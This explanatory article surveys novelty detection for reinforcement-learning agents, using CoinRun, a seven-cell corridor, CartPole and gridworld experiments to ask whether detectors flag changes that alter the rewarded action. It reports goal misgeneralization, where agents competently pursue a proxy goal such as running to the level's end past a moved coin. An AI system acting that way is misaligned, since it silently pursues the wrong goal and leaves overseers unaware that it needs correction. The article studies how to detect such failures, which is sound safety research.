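# Novelty detection for reinforcement-learning agents, and whether it finds the changes that matter for reward

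## How agents are trained and what can change afterwards

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It is used in areas such as video games, robotics and nuclear fusion. Training can cover only some of the situations an agent will later meet. For example, dust may settle on a camera, a motor may weaken, or somebody may move the object that a robot should fetch. Novelty detection is the task of noticing such changes automatically, soon enough for a person or a backup controller to take over. Much of the literature calls this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because the new situations fall outside the distribution the agent was trained on.

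Only some changes to an agent's environment should trigger an alarm. Repainting a warehouse wall alters every image from a robot's camera but leaves the robot's job the same. Moving a shelf may alter few pixels yet make the robot's learned route useless. Anyone choosing a detector will want to know whether it responds more readily to changes like the moved shelf, which alter the action that earns reward, than to changes like the paint.

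### Learning to play CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game simple enough to describe in full. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The agent receives a fixed positive reward for collecting the coin and no other reward. A level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. The game generates each level from a numeric seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

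The state is the complete situation at one time step, which in CoinRun includes the positions of the character, the obstacles and the coin. The agent receives an observation of the state, here an image centred on the character. The agent then takes an action, such as moving right or jumping, and the game returns a reward and the next state. The policy, $\pi(a \mid o)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ after an observation $o$. In current agents, a neural network computes these probabilities.

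Training aims at a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a coin worth 10 points that the character reaches on the 200th step adds about 8.2 to the return at the start. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps following policy $\pi$. Many training methods train two networks together, an actor that computes the policy and a critic that estimates value. Training uses the critic's estimates to update the actor, but the actor chooses actions without them, so the policy and the value estimates can become inconsistent.

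With enough training levels and enough time, standard algorithms learn a near-optimal policy for all CoinRun levels, including levels not used in training. A new level from the same generator still belongs to the training distribution, and the agent can handle it, so a detector that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar level would be useless.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Nearly all detectors compute a score from what they can observe, either at each time step or once per episode (one play of a level), and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They differ in how they compute the score.

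Suppose a tester runs four unchanged episodes, which score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and three changed episodes, which score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three changed episodes with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but also flags one of the four unchanged episodes. This raises the false-positive rate, the share of unchanged episodes that set off an alarm, from 0 to 25 per cent.

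AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures detection without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of changed cases detected against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average. In the example, the changed episode scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

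Detection delay is the number of time steps between the start of a change and the alarm. Shortening it generally means accepting more false alarms, whose rate depends heavily on whether they are counted per step or per episode. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per step, 87 per cent of unchanged 200-step episodes would contain at least one false alarm if the steps were independent. One response is to accumulate evidence across steps. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier detectors for deciding on each step's score alone. It instead accumulates scores with CUSUM (cumulative sum), a statistical rule that can detect a small shift that persists.

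None of these measures depends on whether a change matters for reward. For example, 90 per cent of the changed episodes in a test set might have a new background and the other 10 per cent a moved coin. A detector that always scores episodes with a new background above unchanged ones, but does no better than chance on those with a moved coin, would have an AUROC of 0.95.

### Five parts of the interaction that can change

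Papers on the subject often announce robustness to "distribution shift" after trying one or two disturbances. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, object to this and propose that authors name the part of the interaction that changed. They start from a single step, in which a state $s$ gives rise to an observation $o$, an action $a$, a next state $s'$ and a reward $r$, and they factor its probability:

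$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\, p(o \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, o)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

Each factor is a place where a change can enter. The first counts separately only at the start of an episode, where it is the initial-state distribution $p(s_0)$, because every later state comes out of the transition before it. In CoinRun the five parts look like this:

| Part | Factor | A change of this kind in CoinRun |
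|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | $p(s_0)$ | The coin starts in the middle of the level |
| Observation mechanism | $p(o \mid s)$ | The image reaches the agent blurred or mirrored |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s, o)$ | Engineers run the network at lower numerical precision, and its choices shift |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | A jump lifts the character half as high |
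| Reward mechanism | $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | Touching the coin pays nothing |

The moved coin stands in the first row. Touching it still pays exactly what it paid in training, so the reward mechanism is intact, and yet the old route no longer reliably leads to the reward. A detector built to watch for changes in the reward rule itself would have nothing to find. (The classification does assume that the state includes the coin's position. If a modeller left it out, the same event would show up as a change in the reward mechanism.)

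A new background is also hard to classify. According to *Network Randomization* (2019), CoinRun chooses the look of each level from themes that include 34 backgrounds and 6 ground styles, and these do not significantly affect the game's dynamics. A 35th background that first appears after training could count as a change in the initial state if the theme is part of the state, or in the observation mechanism if the theme is part of how the game displays the state. On the first reading, it belongs in the same row as the moved coin. Identifying the part that changed therefore helps locate the change but doesn't establish whether it alters the rewarded action.

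Wibowo and colleagues also distinguish the source of a change from its timing. Changes can occur between training and deployment, during operation, or both. Variation in the data does not by itself count as a change. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule constantly produce different images, but the agent trained with that rule. If the obstacles begin to move two cells per step, the dynamics have changed.

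Their most useful example for anyone building a detector is a change that cannot be detected from the first observation of each episode alone. An agent starts on the left side of a scene with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. After the change, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera mirrors the picture. The first picture therefore shows "left" in 70 per cent of episodes in both conditions, although the starting probabilities and the camera have both changed. The change becomes detectable once the agent moves and the picture shifts the wrong way. According to them, how to identify the changed part from observed data remains an open problem.

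### What "semantic" means in reinforcement learning

Two older terms from image classification, covariate shift and semantic shift, cause confusion when applied to reinforcement learning. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes while the distribution of labels stays the same, as when a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives drawings of cats and dogs. Under semantic shift, the labels change too, as when the same network receives a picture of a horse. The word "semantic" fits in classification because none of the labels the network can return is correct for the horse.

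Nasvytis and colleagues adapt the terms "sensory anomaly" and "semantic anomaly" to RL because, as they point out, RL data has no labels. They define a sensory anomaly as one that changes the observations but not the environment's dynamics, and a semantic anomaly as one that changes the transition dynamics. Neither definition involves reward. In their test environments, they add noise that is correlated over time at one of two points. Noise added to the state after the transition, before it reaches the agent, resembles a faulty camera and counts as sensory. Noise added before the transition affects what happens next, so it counts as semantic.

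The RL sense of "semantic" has little to do with whether a change matters for reward. Slightly weaker gravity in CoinRun is a semantic anomaly, although the character may still clear the same pits with the same button presses. The moved coin cannot be a semantic anomaly because it leaves the dynamics unchanged. The nearest label is sensory, since the images differ, but a new background would get the same label. In the earlier benchmarks that Nasvytis and colleagues describe, the semantic anomalies are changes such as altered gravity or a constant factor applied to the velocity of a simulated robot's body parts. A high score on these anomalies is evidence that a detector finds changes in physics, and a buyer would be wrong to read it as evidence that the detector finds changes in the task.

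### The moved-coin experiment

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right. (Later papers mostly cite the revised version under Langosco's name.) They used proximal policy optimization, a standard actor-critic method, and trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. They then put the agents on levels where the coin lay at a random position that the character could reach.

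The agents still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they mostly ran past the coin and sometimes bumped into it on the way. The goal "get to the far right" best predicts this behaviour, and on the training levels it had earned the same reward as "get the coin". This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Koch and colleagues first called it an objective robustness failure and contrasted it with a capability failure, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

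A success rate alone can conceal the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a script that cycled at random through moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava, and the paper shows it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues scored their agent differently from Koch and colleagues, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable. They also contrast this agent with their own proprietary method, though its behaviour agrees with what the other groups found.

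Koch and colleagues then tested what the agent had learned by making the end wall permeable, a change in the transition dynamics. In all 114 episodes in which the character reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. The critic gave its highest values to positions just left of the wall, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value being at the wall, and neither had learned that the coin was the goal. This could make detection harder for a detector that reads the agent's own networks, because they may contain little information about the object that determines the reward.

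The same pattern appears in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. An agent trained with twice as many chests as keys went out of its way to collect every key when there were twice as many keys as chests. Both changes are to the number or position of objects at the start of an episode. In a third case, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and almost always went for the star. The training reward does not determine which object should count as the goal, so it does not determine whether the agent made a mistake.

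### When training includes other coin positions

The failure depends heavily on the training levels. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels, then tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. The more often the coin had been moved in training, the less often the agent ran to the end of the level without collecting it.

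Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has memory. They varied the range of coin positions instead of the frequency of displaced coins. In each condition, the possible positions were spaced a tenth of the level's length apart, from a chosen point to the right-hand end. Results were averaged over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. The agent trained only with coins at the far end again ran past coins in the middle. An agent trained with coins at any of the three positions in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level collected coins across the whole level. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the first agent's average reward, so the coins it collected were ones it had run into by chance.

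These results suggest that whether a change matters depends on the agent's trained policy, so any test of whether it matters has to refer to a particular policy. When the coin is moved to the middle of the level, an agent that trained with the coin at the end fails, while an agent from the 20 per cent condition still collects it in the same levels. A detector that does not flag the moved coin may therefore be wrong for the first agent and right for the second.

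Shah and colleagues also limit goal misgeneralization to cases where the agent could carry out the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do so. An example from a 3D navigation game shows how this differs from a loss of ability. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and accumulated negative reward. Both changes matter for reward, but the flipped view might be easier to catch because a stuck agent looks broken. A competent agent with the wrong goal gives no such sign, so it is an open question whether it would ask for help.

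Agents trained on more varied environments still need novelty detection. According to the theoretical analysis in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), training that approximately maximises average return can still produce goal misgeneralization, but training that minimises worst-case expected regret cannot. Regret is the best return achievable in an environment minus the return the agent's policy gets there. In the paper's experiments on generated gridworlds, domain randomization, the usual method of drawing training environments at random, produced goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not find the policy that minimises worst-case expected regret in every case.

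## Deciding whether a change alters the rewarded action

Judging whether a change matters for a trained policy requires knowing the best actions in the changed environment. A tester who controls the simulator can work these out, but a deployed detector usually cannot.

### The test in symbols

Let $M$ be the training environment and $M'$ the environment after the change. The optimal action value $Q^*_{M'}(s,a)$ is the expected return in $M'$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The gap of an action is how much it falls short of the best one:

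$$\Delta_{M'}(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*_{M'}(s,a') - Q^*_{M'}(s,a)$$

A change is reward-relevant for a policy $\pi$ if $\pi$ takes an action with a positive gap in some state it visits in $M'$. If $\pi$ takes only actions with zero gap, the change is a nuisance change.

Regret gives the size of the loss, and it equals the expected sum of the gaps along an episode:

$$G_{M'}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_{M'}(\pi') - V_{M'}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Delta_{M'}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

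The second equality holds because each gap is the value lost at one step, and the losses add up. Regret is therefore zero exactly when the policy takes only best actions in the states it visits.

A trained network usually gives every action some small probability, so its regret is above zero even in training. A tester can therefore count a change as reward-relevant if it raises regret by more than a chosen amount. In a large game, nobody can compute the best return exactly, but a tester can compare the agent with any better policy, such as a copy of the agent trained further on the changed levels. The difference between their returns is a lower limit on the agent's regret. Failing to find a better policy does not prove that the change is a nuisance.

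The closest published match to these two terms classifies levels by goals instead of policies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* starts from a true goal, such as "go to the cheese", and a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true-goal return more than $C$ below the maximum. This classification has two limitations. Someone has to name the proxy goal, and a particular agent may still do well on a distinguishing level, because the definition only requires that some proxy-optimal policy does badly there. Testing the agent's own policy avoids both problems.

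### A corridor with seven cells

A corridor has seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 4 and can step left or right. Stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. Each step gives a reward of −1. In training, the goal is in cell 7, and reaching it adds a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode stops after 20 steps. Later rewards count in full ($\gamma = 1$). The trained policy always goes right and reaches the goal in three steps, for a return of 7, the highest possible.

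The table gives results for five changes. In the invisible version of the moved-goal change, the display never shows the goal, during training or afterwards.

| Change | Policy's return | Best return | Regret | Observations | Transition rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls recoloured | 7 | 7 | 0 | Every image differs | Same |
| Goal visibly moved to cell 1 | −20 | 7 | 27 | The goal appears at the left end | Same |
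| Invisible goal moved to cell 1 | −20 | 7 | 27 | Same until the agent reaches cell 7 | Same movement, but episodes end at cell 1 instead of cell 7 |
| Goal payment halved to 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Same | Same |
| Goal visibly moved to cell 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 | The goal appears one cell further left | Same |

The regret of 27 is the sum of the gaps at each step, where the state includes the number of steps left. With the goal in cell 1, each of the three steps to the right has a gap of 2, one point for the step and one for the extra step back. The agent then pushes against the wall in cell 7, six steps from the goal. The first eleven pushes have a gap of 1 each. The twelfth has a gap of 10, because it leaves five steps for a six-step journey, so the agent can no longer get the reward at the goal. After that, no action is better than any other, so the gaps are zero. The total is 6 + 11 + 10 = 27.

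Moving the goal to cell 6 shows why the test covers only the states that the policy visits. Going right would now be a mistake in cell 7, but the agent never reaches cell 7 because the episode ends in cell 6. Halving the reward for reaching the goal leaves the policy optimal by a wide margin. An agent that never reaches the goal gets −20, so the reward for reaching it would have to fall below −17 before avoiding the goal became better.

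### Different input, lower return, different best action

A change can make the input look different, lower the return, or alter the best action, and discussions of novelty often fail to distinguish these effects. Recolouring the corridor's walls changes only the input. Halving the reward lowers the return but leaves the input and the best action the same. Moving the invisible goal alters the best action and lowers the return, although the input at first looks familiar.

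The best action can also change without any fall in the return. Suppose a second goal, worth 30, appears in cell 1 while the old goal stays in cell 7. The policy still earns 7, but going left would earn 27, so its regret is 20. A monitor that checked only for falling returns would miss this change. It would also raise a false alarm in the case where the reward halved.

Regret can also miss important changes. If someone removes the goal, every policy gets −20 and regret is zero. The definition above makes this a nuisance change, yet an operator would surely want to know about it. The classification depends on which actions are available. If the agent could end the episode on its first step by calling for help, with the usual penalty of 1, the best return would be −1 and the regret 19. Testers therefore have to decide whether stopping counts as an action before they label any changes.

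### Visible and invisible goal moves

A visible goal is part of the state, so moving it changes only the initial-state distribution, as with the moved coin in CoinRun. In a gridworld, a step to the right still moves the agent one cell, and the episode still ends when the agent and the goal are in the same cell.

A perfect model of the transition rule would therefore make no errors while the policy lost 27 points. A learned model might make errors, but they would come from its inexperience with goals in cell 1, and it might make similar errors about recoloured walls. Wibowo and colleagues count appearance that stays fixed through an episode as part of the initial state, so in their taxonomy the recoloured walls and the visibly moved goal are the same kind of change. Both changes are also visible in the first image.

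When the goal is invisible, the agent can observe only its own cell. If the state also leaves out the goal, the reward mechanism has changed. Stepping from cell 6 to cell 7 used to bring a net reward of 9 and now brings −1, while stepping from cell 2 to cell 1 now brings 9. The agent's first two steps produce the same observations and rewards as in training. The first evidence of the change comes on the third step, when the agent doesn't receive the goal reward and the episode doesn't end. In a task where episodes continued after the goal reward, the missing reward would be the only sign.

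### Novelty and regret in CartPole

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) treats difference and regret as separate quantities and defines novelty at three levels. A world novelty is a state of the world whose dissimilarity from every state experienced so far exceeds a threshold. An observation novelty meets a similar condition, applied to the agent's sensor readings. An agent novelty is an observation that the agent fails to match to any familiar internal state, or assigns to a special "novel" state, which amounts to an alarm.

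Regret is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action. Boult and colleagues distinguish world regret, which only an oracle with full access to the world can compute, from observation regret, which compares the agent with the best one working from the same observations.

Boult and colleagues use the example of CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of its own push. They built a near-optimal agent that always uses the original physics to simulate each push one step ahead, then picks the better one. They measured dissimilarity as a prediction error, the average squared difference between the next observations under the old and new physics from the same observation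 and action.

Changing the strength of the push and adding a steady horizontal force on the cart both raised the prediction error. The agent kept the pole up as well as before across a wide range of push strengths and gravity settings, but the horizontal force lowered its performance, and a larger force lowered it more. A steady sideways force can reverse which push is right, whereas a stronger push still works in the same direction. A detector that measured only prediction error would respond to both changes, although only the horizontal force made the agent's choices wrong. The agent probably tolerated changes in push strength partly because it had only two actions. A controller that also chose the size of each push might have to adjust.

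When the change is extreme, the pole falls whatever the agent does, for example when the horizontal force exceeds the force of the agent's push. As with the missing goal in the corridor, the return drops sharply even though no better action exists.

They use "managed novelty" for a world novelty with minimal effect on regret, which is the nearest match to a nuisance change. Their "nuisance novelty" is one where world regret and observation regret differ significantly, so it can still be highly reward-relevant. The invisible goal move would be an example. An oracle knows from the start that the agent should go left, while the best agent limited to the observations would also go right at first, because nothing yet looks different. On finding cell 7 empty, that agent could turn round, reach cell 1 on the ninth step and earn 1. So 6 of the 27 points of regret come from not seeing the goal, and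 the other 21 come from failing to react.

Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid managed and nuisance novelties, or at least account for them in their metrics. But a test of selectivity needs managed novelties as comparison cases. Their framework is well suited to labelling changes in a simulator, where the tester can act as the oracle. It does not supply a detector because, as they point out, nobody can know the risk of an unknown state until that state becomes known.

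### The underdetermination argument

There is a simple argument that a detector cannot tell whether a moved coin matters if its only information about the task is the training data, including the rewards, and one new observation.

In the moved-coin experiment, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" both fit the training data $D$. Let $o$ be a new image with the coin in the middle of the level. The detector should raise an alarm if the real task is to reach the coin, since running past it would be a mistake, but not if the task is to reach the right end, since running past the coin would then be correct. The detector computes its score from $D$ and $o$, which are identical in the two cases, so it must give the same result for both.

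Randomizing the alarm does not help. If the detector raises an alarm with probability $q$, its false-alarm rate is $q$ when the task is to reach the right end, and its miss rate is $1-q$ when the task is to reach the coin. The two rates add up to 1 for every $q$, as they would if the detector ignored its input. Neither more training levels of the same kind nor a larger network would help.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the revised report of the moved-coin experiment, compares the problem to one in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy that spreads its choices over all the best actions narrows the possible reward functions only to those with the same optimal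 policies. This result holds for a given transition function. For example, a large reward behind a locked door does not affect the best actions until somebody unlocks the door.

A detector that has the policy but no record of rewards is even worse off. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) repeats the well-known observation that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any policy, provided that actions the policy does not take may also be optimal. Under that reward, all actions are equally good, so no change could matter.

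In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to tell apart aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs from its internal features. A standard distance measure had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful feature dimensions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those dimensions required access to the new images, and a choice that helped with one set of new images made detection worse on others. These experiments did not involve agents, but an agent whose training never required it to represent the coin's position may similarly lack the features needed to detect a change in that position.

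Even answering the easier question of whether an input comes from a new distribution requires assumptions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that the learning theory of OOD detection is not distribution-free, meaning its guarantees depend on which distributions can occur.

### How far the argument reaches

The same argument applies to changes other than moved goals. If all the training corridors had grey walls, the data also fit the rule "reaching the goal is rewarded in grey corridors, and reaching cell 1 is rewarded in all others". Under that rule, repainting the walls another colour makes going right a mistake. The rule is far-fetched, but the data don't exclude it, so treating new paint as harmless requires an assumption about which rewards are likely.

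It rules out only the claim that a detector flags moved coins because they matter for reward. A detector can still flag them because their position is unusual.

The argument also does not apply where the competing goals agree. When the goal moves to cell 6, going right is best for both "reach the goal" and "reach the right end". The goals also agree if the goal stays in cell 7 but the controls are reversed, so that the command to go right moves the agent left. The agent's first step then goes the wrong way, and it ends up against the wrong wall with a regret of 27 under either goal. A detector could correctly classify the reversed controls as reward-relevant without knowing which goal was real. A moved goal is harder to classify when the two goals require different actions.

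The training data can also contain more information than the agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze and varied the region's size between training runs. Any region larger than one cell offers some evidence against "go to the corner", yet the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows how this can happen. Suppose returns are scaled between 0 and 1 and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy is at most $\varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy can still count as approximately optimal. A detector that works from the training data might therefore recognise that a moved goal matters when one that reads the agent's networks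 could not.

### What breaks the tie

A task description can rule out "reach the right end" as the goal before the agent takes a step. The detector would still have to find the coin in the image and predict that the trained policy will miss it. A reward function written in code can also rule out that goal if the detector can evaluate it, but a simulator's reward code may use internal variables that aren't visible in a camera image. The paper on minimax regret also cites a 2023 study by Starace that used natural-language task descriptions to influence which goal an agent learns.

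Reward feedback after the change can also distinguish between the hypotheses. With the goal visibly in cell 1, the agent arrives in cell 7 on its third step and receives −1. Under "reach the right end" it would have received 9, so it can rule out that hypothesis. But by then the agent has made three wrong moves, and many deployed systems receive no reward signal. The feedback must also be reliable in unfamiliar situations. The minimax-regret paper assumes that it is, but warns that in practice reward functions may be wrong in these situations. The paper mentions an alternative that Trinh and colleagues studied in 2024, in which the agent detects an unfamiliar situation and accepts a penalty to ask an expert for the best action. This can prevent the mistake, but the agent needs a good detector to decide when to ask.

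The remaining possibility is to assume that some rewards are more likely than others. If $P(R)$ is the probability given to reward function $R$ before seeing any data, Bayes' rule gives $P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$. "Reach the goal" and "reach the right end" fit the training data equally well, so their relative odds stay where they started. The detector can then score a change by its expected regret:

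$$\sum_R P(R \mid D)\, G^R_{M'}(\pi)$$

Here $G^R_{M'}(\pi)$ is the policy's regret in the changed environment if $R$ is the true reward. When the goal visibly moves to cell 1, regret is 27 under "reach the goal" and 0 under "reach the right end". If the two rewards are equally likely, the score is 13.5. If the designer gives a probability of 0.01 to rules under which new paint reverses the correct direction, the score for recoloured walls is 0.27. The moved goal now scores 50 times as high as the paint, entirely because of the assumed probabilities.

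Methods that compare competing reward hypotheses therefore depend heavily on the choice of probabilities. A network's built-in preferences may be a poor substitute for the designer's judgement. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or that give reward more often. A detector trained on the same data with similar preferences could also favour "reach the right end" and score the moved coin as harmless.

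## Detecting change from uncertainty in value estimates

A designer can train several estimates of value and measure how much they disagree, instead of assigning probabilities to competing reward functions. The estimates should be close together where the training data was enough to determine the value, and further apart elsewhere. This spread, called value uncertainty, concerns expected reward, so it might seem more likely than a measure of visual novelty to detect the changes that matter.

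### Uncertainty from noise and from lack of data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more data would not remove. If one step in ten failed at random in the seven-cell corridor, the return would vary between episodes no matter how long the agent trained. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. An agent that has never seen the goal at the left end of the corridor cannot reliably predict its return there, but could learn to do so in a few episodes. A detector needs to isolate epistemic uncertainty so that it does not raise alarms in familiar but noisy places.

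*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring epistemic uncertainty in the agent's value network. The method relies on an older result that this uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data, $\sigma_{epis}(x) \propto 1/p(x)$. Because this relation does not include reward, uncertainty should rise for any input that was rare in training. A preference for reward-relevant changes would have to come from somewhere else, such as the features the value network has learned.

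### Getting several estimates from one network

Sedlmeier and colleagues' agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ for every action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the highest discounted estimate for the next state. They compared four networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, that give several estimates per action instead of the usual one.

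Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off neurons each time the network runs, so repeated runs on the same input give different values. In the experiments, each neuron stayed active with probability 0.95 and the network ran ten times. Concrete dropout works the same way, except that the network learns a dropout rate for each layer. Learning the rate is attractive in reinforcement learning because a hand-tuned rate may become unsuitable as the agent improves and the data change.

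A bootstrap network has several output layers, called heads, on top of shared hidden layers. A random mask decides which heads train on each data point. The network in the study had ten heads, and each data point trained a given head with probability 0.2. The fourth network adds a random prior, which is a second network whose random weights never change and whose output is added to that of the heads. The heads learn to cancel this output on the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, they may cancel it badly and in different ways, which makes their estimates differ more.

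For $K$ estimates $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K$ from runs or heads, the uncertainty score is their variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{ep} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{y}_k^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{y}_k\Big)^2$$

A dropout network can also estimate the noise in the return, $\sigma$. The total variance is then $\sigma^2$ plus the expression above. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) bases detection on the second part alone.

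Suppose five heads estimate what a policy that always moves right will earn from cell 4 of the corridor. With the goal in cell 7, as in training, they give 6.9, 7.0, 7.1, 7.0 and 7.0. The mean is 7 and the variance 0.004. After the goal visibly moves to cell 1, they might give 7, 2, −4, 5 and −10. The mean is now 0 and the variance 38.8, so almost any variance threshold would detect the change.

Value estimates can vary across heads even when every head ranks the same action highest. In training, stepping left first and then going right would earn 2 points less than going right throughout. If each head kept that difference after the change, all five would still rank going right higher. The variance of 38.8 would then reflect uncertainty about how much the agent will earn, and the variance of the difference between the two actions would be zero. A designer looking for changes that affect reward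 might therefore score the difference, although the experiments below score the value itself.

### The mirror gridworld

Sedlmeier and colleagues built a grid 12 cells wide and 4 high, with a wall dividing it into left and right halves. In training, the agent started at a random position in the left half and had to reach a target at a random position in the right half by moving up, down, left or right. It lost 1 point for each step except the step onto the target, which earned 100 points and ended the episode. The network received three 12 × 4 input layers marking the positions of the agent, the target and the walls. For the test, they swapped the halves, so the agent started on the right and the target lay on the left. The agent never trained in this version, which they called the mirror environment.

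The tests used copies of each network saved across 10,000 training episodes, and averaged the uncertainty of the chosen actions over 30 runs. Both bootstrap networks gave higher uncertainty in the mirror environment than in the training environment throughout training, while their uncertainty in the training environment fell. The random prior widened the gap between the two environments.

Neither dropout network reliably separated the two environments. Uncertainty was sometimes higher in the mirror environment, especially early on, but the order reversed later in training. In the training environment, uncertainty sometimes rose as the agent collected more data. Earlier work had predicted this for ordinary dropout, whose spread does not shrink with more data. Concrete dropout should have adapted, and Sedlmeier and colleagues left open whether its failure was general or due to their gridworld.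 *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that there is no explicit evidence that the uncertainty of bootstrap networks shrinks with more data either. Their uncertainty did fall in the gridworld, which is some evidence that it shrinks, but only from one small environment.

The mirror test moved both the goal and the agent's start, so it cannot show which change raised the uncertainty. Two further conditions would separate them. Putting both the start and the goal on the right would move only the start, and uncertainty should change little because trained agents already crossed the right half on their way to the goal. Putting both on the left would move only the goal.

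The score would also likely be high for a reason unrelated to reward. The target never appeared in the left half during training, so the inputs for those cells were always zero and training had no data for adjusting the weights attached to them. A target in one of those cells therefore sends an essentially random signal into the network. A harmless object would also send such a signal if it activated an input that had always been zero.

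### A test that moved only the landing pad

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) classified a sample as out-of-distribution if its uncertainty exceeded the mean for the training samples plus one standard deviation. This threshold is low enough that, if the uncertainties followed a normal distribution, about 16 per cent of the training samples would exceed it.

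In their new gridworld tests, the start and goal regions moved towards each other one column at a time, so both still changed together. In their second environment, a modified rocket-landing game called LunarLander, only the goal moved. In training, the landing pad lay at the upper left, with its centre between 2 and 5 on the horizontal axis and between 6 and 12 on the vertical axis. Each of five test configurations shifted both ranges one unit further towards the lower right.

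They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of changed samples that set off an alarm).

| Environment | F1, bootstrap networks | F1, concrete dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.674 to 0.958 | 0.020 to 0.738 |
| LunarLander | Up to 0.903 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The bootstrap networks scored higher the further the environment moved from training, and their uncertainty rose as the agent's return fell. The link between distance and score comes partly from the labels. Every sample from the first LunarLander test configuration counts as changed, but if the landing pads are spread evenly over their ranges, five in nine of the pads in that configuration lie where pads also lay in training.

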